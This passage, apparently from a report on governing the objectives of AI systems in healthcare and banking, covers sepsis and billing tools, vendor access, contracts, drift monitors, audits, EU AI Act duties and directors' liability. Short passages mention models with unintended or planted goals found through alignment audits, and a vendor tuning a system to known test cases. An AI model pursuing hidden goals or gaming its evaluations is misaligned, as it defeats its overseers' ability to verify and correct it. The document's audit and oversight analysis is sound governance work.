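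Suppose a clinic charges $90 for an ordinary visit and $130 for a complex one. Of every 1,000 visits, 400 are complex, but hurried doctors record enough detail to justify the higher charge for only 300. A tool that captures the missing detail earns the clinic $4,000 it is owed. If the tool classifies 500 visits as complex, the clinic collects another $4,000 by billing 100 ordinary visits at the higher rate. Doctors save time in both cases, and the finance department sees only that income has risen.

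Training labels can hide whether a coding tool's objective is accuracy or revenue. A vendor might train its tool on the codes that insurers paid. But insurers pay many claims without reading the notes, so an inflated code that nobody challenged would enter the training data as correct. The hospital could check by having independent coders review a random sample of visits from the recordings, without seeing the tool's suggestions. It should count both the codes that are too high and those that are too low. A tool whose objective is accuracy will sometimes recommend a lower-paying code than the doctor would have chosen, and if it almost never does, the hospital has reason to suspect that its objective is revenue.

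Few of the bodies in the table above would look into this. The same 2016 law excluded billing software from the definition of a medical device, and the section 1557 duty concerns tools that support clinical decisions. That leaves mainly fraud law, under which a hospital can be liable for claims that it knew, or recklessly failed to notice, were false. Compliance staff therefore have a strong reason to test for overcharging, but much less reason to test whether the notes still describe the patient accurately.

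Billing tools can also distort clinical ones. Medicare generally pays a hospital more for treating sepsis than for treating a simple infection, so a documentation tool that increases income may prompt doctors to record sepsis more often. Any model trained on billing codes, as Epic's first sepsis model was, would then learn from the additional sepsis codes.

### Local tests and central ones

The results for Epic's models support local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version, one of the four health systems would have had to set its alerts at a score of 14 and another at 37. The first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A single accuracy figure on a national certificate would have given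 any one of these hospitals very little information about how the model would perform there.

A bad label, on the other hand, is the same at every hospital that buys the model, so it makes little sense for hundreds of them to look for it separately. Most didn't look, or didn't publish what they found. TechTarget reports that researchers at Northwell Health, a New York health system, reviewed independent tests of Epic's tools for predicting sepsis, deterioration and readmission. Their review included only 22 studies published between January 2018 and August 2025, covering 34 sites. Wong and colleagues' 2021 paper appeared three years after the first sepsis model's release.

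The Coalition for Health AI once proposed a network of assurance laboratories that would test models for many hospitals. Critics objected that the coalition's members, which include large technology companies and academic hospitals, would gain influence over the approval of their competitors' products. A laboratory would also struggle to test the second Epic model, because each health system trains its own version.

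It would be more workable for a central body to examine the parts that every customer shares, above all the label, and publish its findings, while hospitals test accuracy, thresholds and the number of alerts on their own patients. Small hospitals would pool their cases. Some faults will show up only in local tests. For example, Epic's second model can't give reliable scores in the first hour until a routine blood count comes back. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria in that first hour with no blood count available, and the hospital could have learned this only from its own records.

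## Vendor systems and changes after approval

An institution that buys an AI system has to ask the vendor what it trained the system to do, and the answer can go out of date because the vendor may retrain the system, replace the underlying model or add features after the buyer has approved it. How much the buyer knows about the system's objective therefore depends on the access the vendor grants and how early the buyer learns of changes.

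### Four levels of access

Suppose a bank sends a vendor the details of each payment and receives a fraud score, but never sees the model. The bank can use its records of scores and later outcomes to check whether the scores are calibrated and which customers suffer most of the false declines. It can also compare the scores with different outcomes, such as fraud that customers reported and fraud that its own investigators confirmed. If the scores fit customers' reports much better, the vendor probably trained the model on reports. The bank can't be sure, because training on a different label could produce a similar pattern. If the vendor returns only "approve" or "decline", the bank learns even less, and can't tell whether a rise in declines came from a retrained model or a lower threshold.

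A reviewer can learn directly from the vendor's documentation how the label is defined. If the vendor explains that it counts a payment as fraud when the customer reports it within 60 days, the reviewer can compare that definition with the bank's purpose. The reviewer still has to trust that the explanation is true and describes the version now in use.

With test access, the bank can run payments it chooses through a copy of the live system and log the version, the inputs and any rules that changed the result. It can look for a behaviour gap, for instance by submitting legitimate payments from customers who have just moved abroad. It can also run the same payments through two versions of the system and see which decisions differ.

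A few buyers might get the training data or the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. The data are usually more useful for checking the specified objective. A buyer could check a sample of the labels against what really happened, or train a second model on another label and compare the rankings, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with health costs. The label or reward isn't written in the weights. Specialists can search the weights for unintended goals, but some of the better alignment audit tools work without them, using only prompts.

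| Access | Questions about the objective it can answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Do the scores match outcomes? Who bears the mistakes? | What the vendor trained the system to predict |
| Documentation | Which label, reward and constraints does the vendor report, and do they suit the purpose? | Whether the documents match the live system |
| Test access with logs | What does the system do in chosen cases, and what changed between versions? | What it does in cases nobody tried |
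| Weights or training data | Do the labels record what the vendor claims? Would another label rank people differently? | What it will do in new conditions |

More access of one kind doesn't make up for a lack of another. A bank that has a vendor model's weights but no documents may know less about the model's objective than a bank that has one good paragraph about the label the model was trained to predict.

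### What US supervisors ask of banks that buy

The Federal Reserve and other agencies accept in SR 26-2, their April 2026 model-risk guidance, that vendors may withhold code, data or methodology as proprietary, but maintain that the principles of model risk management still apply. They say sound practice includes understanding a vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, and having staff or an outside party validate it. They do not explain how a bank can judge the conceptual soundness of a method it hasn't seen.

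The agencies also want banks to monitor whether vendor models "remain fit for purpose". A validator could use that phrase to question a model's label as well as its accuracy. If a bank customises a vendor's model, it should document, justify and evaluate its adjustments. The agencies don't ask banks to do the same for the label that came with the product, so a bank might defend a small adjustment in detail and write nothing about the label.

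Older advice was more practical about missing information. When a supplier of a critical service would not provide all the information a bank wanted, the OCC (2020) expected the board and management to find other ways to analyse the supplier, set controls to reduce the risk and prepare for interruptions. That advice is no longer in force, but a bank could still follow it. For the fraud service, the bank might test the scores against investigators' findings and limit how many payments it declines without a human check.

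SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic systems, but the OCC's voluntary framework of November 2026 covers them and discusses vendors in more detail. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that the OCC encourages banks to consider how much access a provider's agents have to the bank's systems and customer data, and whether the bank can see what those agents do. The OCC also encourages banks to consider whether contracts specify who is responsible for model errors and harm to customers, whether the vendor must give advance notice of material changes, and whether the bank has sufficient rights to monitor, test, restrict or terminate its use of the system.

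A right to test would help a bank discover some effects of the vendor's training. But none of these considerations directly covers what the vendor rewarded the model for, and the vendor may not know. Greenberg Traurig notes that many software vendors build on AI from other companies, with which the bank has no contract. According to the firm, the OCC's position is that a bank generally remains accountable for managing the risks of its use of AI when it outsources.

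On 11 September 2026, US regulators also proposed replacing their general guidance on suppliers, which dates from 2023. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. The agencies extended the comment period in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

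Small banks may find it hard to follow any of this advice because they depend on a core provider, the company that runs their basic account and payment systems. Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, reports that regulators think these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt the banks' due diligence.

### Contract terms that secure evidence

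A bank has the most influence over a vendor before it signs the contract. The most useful contract term for checking a scoring model would require the vendor to explain how it decided which past cases counted as positive, how long it waited for outcomes, how it weighted each kind of error and which rules it applies after scoring. The vendor would also warrant that the explanation is accurate and update it whenever any of these things change. A hospital could use nearly the same term to find out which past patients counted as having sepsis, and it will have more reason to do so once the federal disclosure cards end.

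The vendor of an AI agent may be unable to describe fully how the agent was trained, so the contract should also secure evidence of how it behaves. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues For Agentic Managed Services* (2026) suggests requiring the provider to keep and share logs, decision traces, records of tool use, version identifiers, evaluation results and, where appropriate, the prompts. The bank should also require a test environment that runs the same version as the live service, because it may otherwise test a different system from the one its customers use.

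Mayer Brown also advises banks to write an agent's purpose into the contract, with testable boundaries. In its example, a customer-service agent may answer account inquiries and schedule appointments but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability for claims. These terms cover only what the agent is permitted to do, so a bank that wants evidence about the agent's objective would add a measurable result, such as how often it mentions payment holidays to borrowers who have lost their jobs.

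Notice of a change is useful only if it gives the bank enough time to test the new version. A bank that needs eight weeks to collect fraud reports gains little from two weeks' notice. The contract could let the bank keep using the approved version during testing, run the new version alongside it without acting on the new scores, and return to the approved version if the results are bad. It should also require the vendor to get the same notice from its own suppliers, because their changes can affect the bank's customers. If the bank terminates the contract, it will need to keep the logs to investigate earlier decisions.

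The way a vendor is paid can give it an incentive that conflicts with the contract's other terms. Mayer Brown recommends defining outsourced services by business results and notes that charges typically vary with volume. If a bank pays for each resolved case, the vendor earns more from an agent that closes cases quickly, much as the vendors in Medicare's WISeR scheme earn more from refusals. The bank could instead make part of the fee depend on a later check of whether borrowers received suitable plans.

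Buyers also need people who can read the evidence. Mayer Brown cites a study by the research firm ISG in which only 21% of enterprises believed they had the internal skills to govern AI-enabled outsourcing. A bank with few specialists and little bargaining power might therefore ask only for the definition of the label, a version number with every result and advance notice of changes. A vendor can supply these with little effort, and one analyst can use them.

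### The vendors' case for confidentiality

Vendors have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A competitor with the weights could copy a product that took years to build. Fraudsters who learned which signals a model relies on could avoid them. Training data may include records from other banks' customers, which the vendor may have no right to share. Even someone with only test access may be able to build an imitation from the model's answers, given enough inputs. National Law Review lists this threat, called model extraction, among those the OCC identifies.

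These reasons are stronger for withholding weights, detailed features and raw data than for withholding the definition of the label. A fraudster gains little from knowing that a vendor counts a payment as fraud when an investigator confirms it, and a competitor could probably guess that. The vendor can also limit how many test cases a bank submits, require a confidentiality agreement, or let an outside validator inspect sensitive material and report only the conclusions.

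The bank is accountable for decisions based on a vendor's label, so it needs at least a short definition of that label. A vendor may reasonably object that even this invites misunderstanding or litigation, since almost any label looks imperfect compared with an ideal. If the vendor refuses to describe the label even in confidence, the bank should limit the system to uses where mistakes are small and easy to reverse.

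Banks should keep some test cases from the vendor. A vendor that receives the cases in advance may tune the system to them, deliberately or not. The bank should also replace the withheld cases from time to time, particularly if the vendor can read the test logs.

### Which changes should reopen approval

When an institution approves a system, it accepts a specified objective and some evidence about the objective the system actually pursues. A change should reopen approval if it alters the specified objective or makes that evidence unreliable. SR 26-2 does not list such changes. Morrison Foerster reports that, under the OCC's framework, a bank may document an AI system's purpose and reassess its risks after a "material change". The bank therefore needs to decide in advance which changes are material.

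| Change | Effect | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer data with the same label and loss | The specified objective stays the same, but behaviour may shift | Run fixed tests, and reopen approval if results leave agreed limits |
| A new label, loss or reward | The specified objective changes | Reopen approval in full |
| A new base model | The system may interpret the same instructions differently | Reopen approval and repeat the behaviour tests |
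| An edited prompt | The goal or its priorities may change | Test every edit, and reopen approval if it affects a goal, priority or exception |
| A new tool or wider permissions | The agent has new ways to pursue the same goal | Reopen approval of what the agent may do |
| A moved threshold | The implied costs of mistakes change | Reopen approval of the cost ratio, without revalidating the scores |

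Whoever approved the original cost ratio should also approve any change to the threshold. If a vendor lowers the score at which payments are declined from 0.9 to 0.6, the implied cost ratio falls from 9 to 1.5. During a fraud attack, staff may have to lower the threshold within the hour, so the policy should allow a temporary change that expires unless someone approves it.

Short prompt edits can differ greatly in importance. Correcting a telephone number needs only a quick test, but adding "quickly" to the loan agent's instructions could affect thousands of borrowers. An institution can also give an agent new tools without changing its prompt or model. Steptoe warns that an agent can become much riskier if the bank lets it decide more on its own, see more customer data or carry out transactions. New uses need similar care, and Mayer Brown reports that the OCC has suggested a system approved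 for internal research may need more review before it deals with customers.

Routine retraining is harder to handle, because repeating the approval every month would overload reviewers. US medical device makers can agree on some changes with the FDA in advance. A bank could make a similar agreement with its vendor that lists the permitted changes, the tests for each and the results that would stop a release. The bank should compare individual decisions as well as totals. Suppose two versions of a model each decline 200 of the same 10,000 past payments, but only 120 payments appear in both sets. Then 160 payments get a different decision even though the decline rate is the same.

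The bank should compare each version with the one it approved as well as with last month's. If every monthly retraining raises the decline rate by 4% of its previous level, a check that allows monthly changes of up to 5% will never raise an alarm, even though a decline rate of 2% will have become 3.2% after a year.

Mayer Brown's *Deal Structuring For Agentic Managed Services* (2026) warns that an agent's behaviour may change along with its data and upstream systems, even if no one deliberately modifies the agent. A list of triggers cannot catch these changes, so the institution also has to monitor the system's decisions.

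### A monitor for drift

Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund that rents an embedding model, which turns news text into numbers, and trades on those numbers. If the vendor upgrades the model, the fund's returns could shift without setting off any alert, because each part of the system still works. Aldridge and Krawciw's check measures how strongly decisions react to costs. A firm can repeat it regularly and compare each result with the level found at validation.

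In a simple case, an agent chooses a position x when each unit costs c. A negative x is a short position, which earns c per unit. The agent minimises

cx + x²/2,

where the second term penalises large positions in either direction. The best choice is x = −c.

Suppose c is equally likely to be 2 or 6. An agent that knows only the average cost, 4, chooses −4, and the formula gives −8 on average. An agent that knows the actual cost chooses −2 or −6 and averages −10. Lower values are better, so the first agent does worse by 2 on average. This difference is the expected *regret*, the loss from acting on an estimated cost instead of the real one.

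The covariance measures how the costs and the informed agent's decisions move together. It is the average of (c − 4) × x, which is (−2 × −2 + 2 × −6) / 2 = −4. The regret is half the size of this covariance.

For the general case, let c̄ be the average cost and x(c) the best decision when the cost is c. Define c_t = c̄ + t(c − c̄), so that the cost moves from its average to its actual value as t goes from 0 to 1. Then

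expected regret = −∫₀¹ Cov(c, x(c_t)) dt.

With several costs, Cov is the sum of each cost's covariance with its own decision. In the example, the halfway costs are 3 and 5, the decisions are −3 and −5, and the covariance of these decisions with the actual costs is −2. The size of the covariance rises steadily from 0 to 4 along the path, so its average is 2.

The identity holds if costs enter the objective linearly, as in cx, and the other terms and the constraints don't depend on them. The estimate must also be the true average cost, and the agent must choose the best decision for whatever cost it receives. An agent that has learned imperfectly doesn't always choose the best decision, so the calculation still measures how it reacts to costs but no longer gives its exact regret.

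How much access a bank needs depends on the decision rule. Aldridge and Krawciw show that the size of the plain covariance, which requires only a record of costs and decisions, is never less than the regret. It is exactly twice the regret when decisions are affine, meaning they change linearly with costs. A position limit can break that relationship. If the agent in the example may not go below −5, the covariance has size 3 and the regret is 1.75, so halving the covariance gives 1.5, which is too low. To calculate the integral instead, the bank must replay decisions at costs between the average and the actual values.

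The monitor can detect some changes to the specified objective. Suppose the vendor halves the penalty on large positions, so the agent minimises cx + x²/4. Its best choice becomes −2c, and the covariance doubles in size from 4 to 8, which a reviewer who recorded the value at approval would notice. But the covariance also grows when costs vary more. If costs were 0 or 8, the original agent would produce a covariance of size 16. Reviewers can avoid this false alarm by replaying the same past costs through each version.

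Aldridge and Krawciw generated all the data for their two example monitors, one for a trading agent and the other for a fraud model. The examples show that a firm can compute the measure from data it can observe, but not how often the measure would detect harmful drift in a live system or how many false alarms it would raise.

The monitor can miss mispriced costs. Suppose the agent in the first example receives costs of 2 and 6, but the real costs are 6 and 10 because everyone has overlooked a charge of 4 per unit. The agent still chooses −2 and −6. The size of the covariance is still 4, even if the reviewer uses the real costs, because adding a constant to every cost doesn't change it. But each decision is 8 worse than the best available decision, which is four times the regret that the monitor reports.

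A fraud model has the same weakness if its cost matrix, the table of what each kind of mistake costs, sets the cost of false declines too low. The model could respond to the wrong figures as it did at approval, so the monitor would show no drift. The bank would have to re-estimate the cost of a false decline to find the error in the matrix.

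## Independent audit of objectives

A bank that has set the cost of a false decline too low is unlikely to find the mistake by asking the team that chose the figure. Someone outside that team has to compare what the bank approved with what the model does, and report to a person who can act on the result. Validators, internal auditors, assurance firms and supervisors all do some of this work. Their reports can look alike, so a director who relies on one needs to know what its writers checked.

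### Four kinds of check

| Check | Who performs it | Against what criteria | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Staff or consultants who did not build the model | The model's intended use and the bank's performance limits | The model's owner and whoever approves its use |
| Internal audit | The bank's own auditors | The bank's policies, and whether those policies are good enough | The board or its audit committee |
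| External assurance | An independent firm | A standard or a written claim, agreed before the work starts | The readers named in the report, such as the board, investors or customers |
| Supervisory examination | A public authority | Law and supervisory guidance | The authority, on the public's behalf |

In their April 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other US agencies keep the usual division between validation and internal audit. Under this division, internal auditors generally judge whether a bank's practices are rigorous and effective instead of repeating the validators' work.

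An internal auditor would therefore check whether the bank's policy requires someone to justify a fraud model's label, and whether anyone did. She doesn't have to decide whether the label is right. If the policy doesn't require a justification, she can report that the process isn't rigorous, even though the agencies no longer mention proxies.

External assurance is less familiar for AI than for company accounts. *What boards should demand from AI*, a newspaper article for directors by Legara, recommends ISAE 3000, an existing standard that accountants use to examine claims about matters other than past financial results. The standard allows either *reasonable* or *limited* assurance. For reasonable assurance, auditors do enough work to state that a claim is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, they do less work and state only that they found nothing to suggest the claim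 is wrong, which a hurried reader can easily mistake for a statement that it is correct.

A firm can also obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. Legara notes that another standard, published in July 2025, sets out the competence that certifying bodies need. The certificate is evidence that the firm has a system for managing its AI, but not that anyone has compared a particular model's label with its purpose.

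### What EU law will require

All these checks are easier if the developers have written down the objective. The EU AI Act will make this a legal duty for *high-risk* systems, the most heavily regulated category of systems that it still allows. The Act's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to cover, among other things, the system's intended purpose, the reasons for the main design choices, how the developers labelled the data, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". The documentation must also explain why the performance metrics are appropriate, describe foreseeable unintended outcomes, and include signed and dated test reports.

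An auditor can use this file to compare the purpose and the target directly, much as the UK's two statements allow. The Act doesn't explicitly require developers to show that the target is a fair substitute for the purpose. They might therefore give a weak reason for choosing the target, but a supervisor could then challenge that reason.

The *provider* must write the file. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A bank is a provider if it builds its own credit model, but usually not if it buys one. Article 18 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to keep the file available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Financial institutions keep it with the records they already hold under financial law.

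The documentation is for the authorities, and a buyer who wants to read it will need a contract that grants access. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives the authorities full access to the documentation and to the data sets used in training, validation and testing. They get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. Starting with documents and data suits a check on the label, which is easier to find there than in code, but is less suitable for checking a decision threshold, which developers may have recorded only in the code. For financial services, the authority is normally the supervisor that already oversees the bank or insurer.

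### Which systems the duty covers

The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes judging people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. It excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank won't have to write this file for a model that only screens card payments for fraud. *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, a note by the law firm William Fry on the Commission's guidelines, says one high-risk function makes the whole system high-risk. A vendor would therefore need the file for a product that scores both fraud and creditworthiness.

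The European Commission's *Article 17* treats a financial firm that complies with financial rules on internal governance as having most of the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires. The exceptions listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 17* include risk management and monitoring after launch. This concession does not cover technical documentation, so a bank can't substitute its governance policy for a record of what its credit model optimises for.

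The Act classifies AI in medical devices differently. An AI safety component is high-risk if EU product law requires an outside body to assess the device, and that body must then also check compliance with the Act. Banks and insurers will assess their own credit and insurance systems before use, without an outside body, so the supervisor will be the first independent party to read the file, and only if it requests it.

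None of these duties applies yet. Those for credit and insurance were due to start in August 2026 and those for medical devices a year later. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

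Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that launches a credit model in November 2027 could run it for years without the file. Replacing the label would probably count as a significant change, but routine retraining might not. The exemption gives a bank a small reason to keep a poor label, because correcting it would bring the model under the Act.

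Small and medium-sized providers, and somewhat larger ones called small mid-caps, will be able to use a simplified form that the Commission has yet to design. If the form has no separate entry for the optimisation target, some vendors may describe that target vaguely.

The duty is least certain for medical devices. Under the Omnibus, the Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements, including the one on technical documentation, where device law offers equivalent protection. It has until August 2027 to specify which requirements it will limit. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would separately change the list of product laws through which the Act applies to devices.

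### An audit of the fraud model

Since the Act leaves out fraud detection, a bank that wants its fraud model audited has to set the terms of the audit itself. In a hypothetical example, the board's audit committee hires a firm that had no part in building or validating the model.

The audit starts with a testable claim. For example, a bank's managers might claim that, from January to June, their fraud model declined payments according to the objective that an independent risk committee approved in December. "Our fraud model is responsible" would be too vague to test. The auditor takes the criteria from the document that the committee signed.

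| Criterion | Evidence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee approved the objective before the model went live | Minutes, signed document, release records | Compare names, dates and versions | Met |
| "Fraud" means a payment the customer did not authorise | Training data, complaints, investigators' files | Relabel 300 payments marked as fraud and 300 marked as honest | 24 of the 300 fraud labels were wrong |
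| Fraud counts 20 to 1 in training, and the bank then converts the scores to probabilities | Code and stored scores | Read the code and repeat the conversion | Met |
| A false decline costs £10 and a missed fraud £90, so the threshold is 10% | Settings and a log of 12 million payments | Recalculate every decision | The threshold was wrong for eight days |
| No other rule changes the decision | Code and the same log | Look for decisions that the score doesn't explain | Met |

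Most of the 24 wrong labels came from disputes over goods that never arrived. Customers had authorised these payments, but the complaints system recorded every dispute as fraud. The auditors and the committee had agreed beforehand to accept errors in up to 5% of fraud labels. The error rate in the sample was 8%, with a likely range of about 5% to 12%, so the auditors report it as a material exception. The developers trained the model on a different label from the one the committee had approved, which partly taught it to decline payments to unreliable shops.

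The auditors found no errors among the 300 payments labelled as honest, but as with the loan agent's 300 test cases, the true error rate could still be nearly 1%. If the bank records one payment in a thousand as fraud, an error rate that high would mean nearly ten undetected frauds for each recorded one. The auditors could learn more by sampling payments labelled as honest that scored just below the threshold, where missed fraud is most likely.

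The other exception began in March, when staff lowered the threshold from 10% to 4% during a fraud attack. The bank's policy allows an emergency change for three days, but this one lasted eleven. At 4%, the bank was treating a missed fraud as 24 times as costly as a false decline, although the committee had approved a ratio of nine.

During the eight extra days, the model declined 2,600 payments that it would have approved at the 10% threshold. Their average fraud score was 6%, so about 156 were fraudulent and 2,444 were honest. Using the committee's values for each outcome, the bank avoided £14,040 of fraud and caused £24,440 of harm to honest customers and its business with them. The net loss of about £10,400 is small for a bank, but thousands of customers had a payment refused under a policy that nobody with the proper authority had approved.

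The auditors then write a *qualified* opinion, meaning they accept the claim except for stated problems. They conclude that the bank ran the model with the approved objective from January to June, except for the wrongly labelled disputes and the eight days in March. The bank corrects the complaints data, retrains the model and makes emergency thresholds expire automatically. The new version needs its own audit because the opinion covers only the versions the auditors examined.

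### Opinions the evidence can support

The auditors can give this opinion with reasonable assurance because approval and implementation leave records. Without needing to understand what the model learned, they can compare a signed document with the code, relabel a sample, and recalculate every decision in the log.

Auditors need evidence about behaviour to give an opinion on the pursued objective. Suppose the same auditors look at 1,000 approved payments by customers who had recently moved abroad. The model gave these payments an average fraud score of 7%, so about 70 should have been fraudulent, but investigators find only 20. The auditors can report that the model overestimated fraud among recent movers during those six months, which is strong evidence of a behaviour gap.

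If the investigators had found 70 frauds, the auditors could have reported that the scores were accurate on average for those payments, but not that they would be accurate under conditions the auditors hadn't tested. Honest auditors would report the conditions tested, the sample sizes and the results, and give no opinion on the rest. The evidence can't support a general opinion on the objective the system pursues, even if the bank asks for one.

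On the separate question of whether the specified objective suits the bank's purpose, auditors can report what the committee considered and what it ignored, and show how many more honest customers the bank would turn away with a different cost ratio. But if auditors set the cost assigned to a false decline themselves, they would later be auditing their own decision.

Even the opinion on implementation covers less when the system is a language-model agent. The auditors can confirm that the bank used the instructions and permissions it approved, but not what the vendor rewarded in training. Alignment audits are a poor basis for an opinion on that training because they can miss goals and raise false alarms.

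### What a clean report is worth

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the companies that build the most capable models. The audits would cover several kinds of risk, including harm from systems that pursue the wrong goal. The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence a report deserves.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status |
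|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best of current practice, and the proposed starting point |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company more broadly | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
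| AAL-4 | Rule out material deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A bank that buys a language model could use these levels to interpret the vendor's audit summary. At AAL-1, the summary would depend heavily on the vendor's honesty. Even AAL-4 is defined in terms of deception by the company, and an honest company may not know its model's objectives.

Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers give deeper access, they usually do so under private contracts and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A buyer should therefore ask who chose the tests and whether the auditors were free to publish bad results. The paper is a proposal, so it doesn't show how well audits at each level would work. Some contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI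 systems and could gain from wider auditing.

The value of a clean audit report depends on how likely the audit was to find a fault if there was one. Suppose one fraud model in five has a seriously unsuitable label, and an audit detects 60% of these and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance that the label is unsuitable falls from 20% to about 9%. If the auditors check only that a committee approved the label, they detect none of the unsuitable ones, and the chance stays at 20%.

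Banks rarely know what share of faults their auditors find, but they could measure it. AI safety researchers plant goals in models to test whether auditors find them, and a bank could plant more ordinary faults. A developer might take a copy of the fraud system and mislabel some records, change its threshold for a week, or add an undocumented exemption. If the auditors miss half of these faults, the audit committee will know how much to trust their next clean report.

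### Independence, standards and cost

An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting that client. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and urge research into other ways of paying for audits. To oversee the auditors, they propose a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the US. A bank can take a smaller step immediately by having the audit committee, rather than the head of payments, choose the firm and set its fee.

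Outside auditors know less about the bank and leave when the work ends. Internal auditors might already know, for example, that the complaints system mixes disputes with fraud. Legara would have internal auditors check that controls work and boards consider outside audits of systems that seriously affect customers or the public. Internal and outside auditors can share evidence, as long as the outside firm retests some of it.

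Missing standards are a harder problem. Legara acknowledges that the methods for applying ISAE 3000 to AI are still developing and that auditors' skills are uneven. In Europe, CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes an October 2025 draft standard on quality management that turns the Act's general requirements into controls a firm can implement and an auditor can check. Even when final, the standard will mainly help auditors examine how a provider works, and they will still need to judge whether a particular label is suitable.

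Without a common standard, a bank could choose criteria that it knows it will meet. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own metrics instead of accepting the company's. That makes sense for tests of behaviour, but to judge whether a bank implemented its approved objective, auditors have to use the objective the bank approved. The bank can attach that objective to the audit opinion so that readers can see how demanding it was, and the auditors should be free to report that it was too easy to meet.

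The amount of work an audit takes depends largely on the bank's records. In the example above, relabelling 600 payments at 20 minutes each takes 200 hours, while recalculating 12 million decisions takes little staff time if the log is complete. If the bank didn't log the model version or the threshold, the auditors have to reconstruct them and may not succeed. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures where possible. The recalculation is a good candidate because the bank could run it every night, and would have noticed the March threshold on the fourth day if it had done so.

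A 200-hour audit could still be too expensive for a small bank that buys its fraud model. As with hospital models, the vendor could commission one audit of the shared label for all its customers. Banks can also save money by auditing fewer models. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that a bank may do little more with immaterial models than identify them and watch for changes. But the agencies judge a model's importance largely by its exposure, such as the size of a portfolio, and by its purpose for the bank. A bank that uses only those measures to choose which models to audit may miss a small model that seriously harms a few customers.

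## Duties of boards and senior managers

If auditors report to a bank's board that its fraud model ran for eight days on a threshold that nobody with the authority to do so had approved, directors who read the report and do nothing are in a weaker legal position than before they read it. But a model's bad decision does not in itself put a director in breach of duty. A court or regulator must also consider what the director was responsible for, what she knew and what she did, and countries differ widely in how much fault they require.

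### Delaware's duty of oversight

Most large listed US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely decide what duties American directors owe their companies. Delaware law matters more for bank models now that the federal guidance on model risk no longer mentions boards. The duty of oversight comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that paid about $250 million after allegations that it had rewarded doctors for referrals. The judge called a claim that directors breached this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win.

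The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach their duty if they utterly fail to set up any system of reporting and controls, or if they have a system and consciously fail to monitor it. The plaintiff must show bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. Its directors were not liable because the bank had a reporting system, even though it had not worked.

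In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court allowed a claim to go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal outbreak of listeria. Managers dealt with food safety, but the board had no committee, schedule or reporting procedure for it. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a lower Delaware court held that officers also owe the duty of oversight within their own areas, though it later dismissed the suit. A chief risk officer who sees signs that a credit model breaks the law would therefore have to act on them or report them. As with directors, the plaintiff must show bad faith.

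These cases mostly concern violations of law. Citigroup's shareholders argued that its directors had ignored warnings about subprime mortgages, but in 2009 a Delaware court refused to treat misjudging a business risk as a failure of oversight. A poorly chosen label will often be this kind of risk. A bank that judges three-year loans by their first year may lose its shareholders' money without breaking any law. If the same label led the bank to refuse far more applicants from one ethnic group, fair-lending law might apply, and a board that had never arranged to hear about lending discrimination would more closely resemble Blue Bell's. The March threshold breached only the bank's own policy, so directors who ignored it would be unwise but probably not liable in Delaware.

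### Reasonable steps in the UK

The UK's Senior Managers Regime has covered banks since 2016 and insurers since 2018. It applies to top executives and the chairs of the board and its main committees, each of whom has a written statement of responsibilities. Other non-executive directors must follow a shorter set of conduct rules.

To penalise a manager under the regime's duty of responsibility, a regulator must show that the firm broke a regulatory requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. The regulator does not have to prove bad faith. No UK rule forbids a bad label in itself, so the regulator would have to show that the firm broke another rule, most likely the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

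If the FCA decided that the eight days of unnecessary declines breached that duty, it would look at what the head of card payments had done to prevent them. She would have a good answer if she had ordered emergency thresholds to expire automatically and received a test report showing that they did, but a poor one if she had approved the three-day limit without ever asking how anyone would enforce it.

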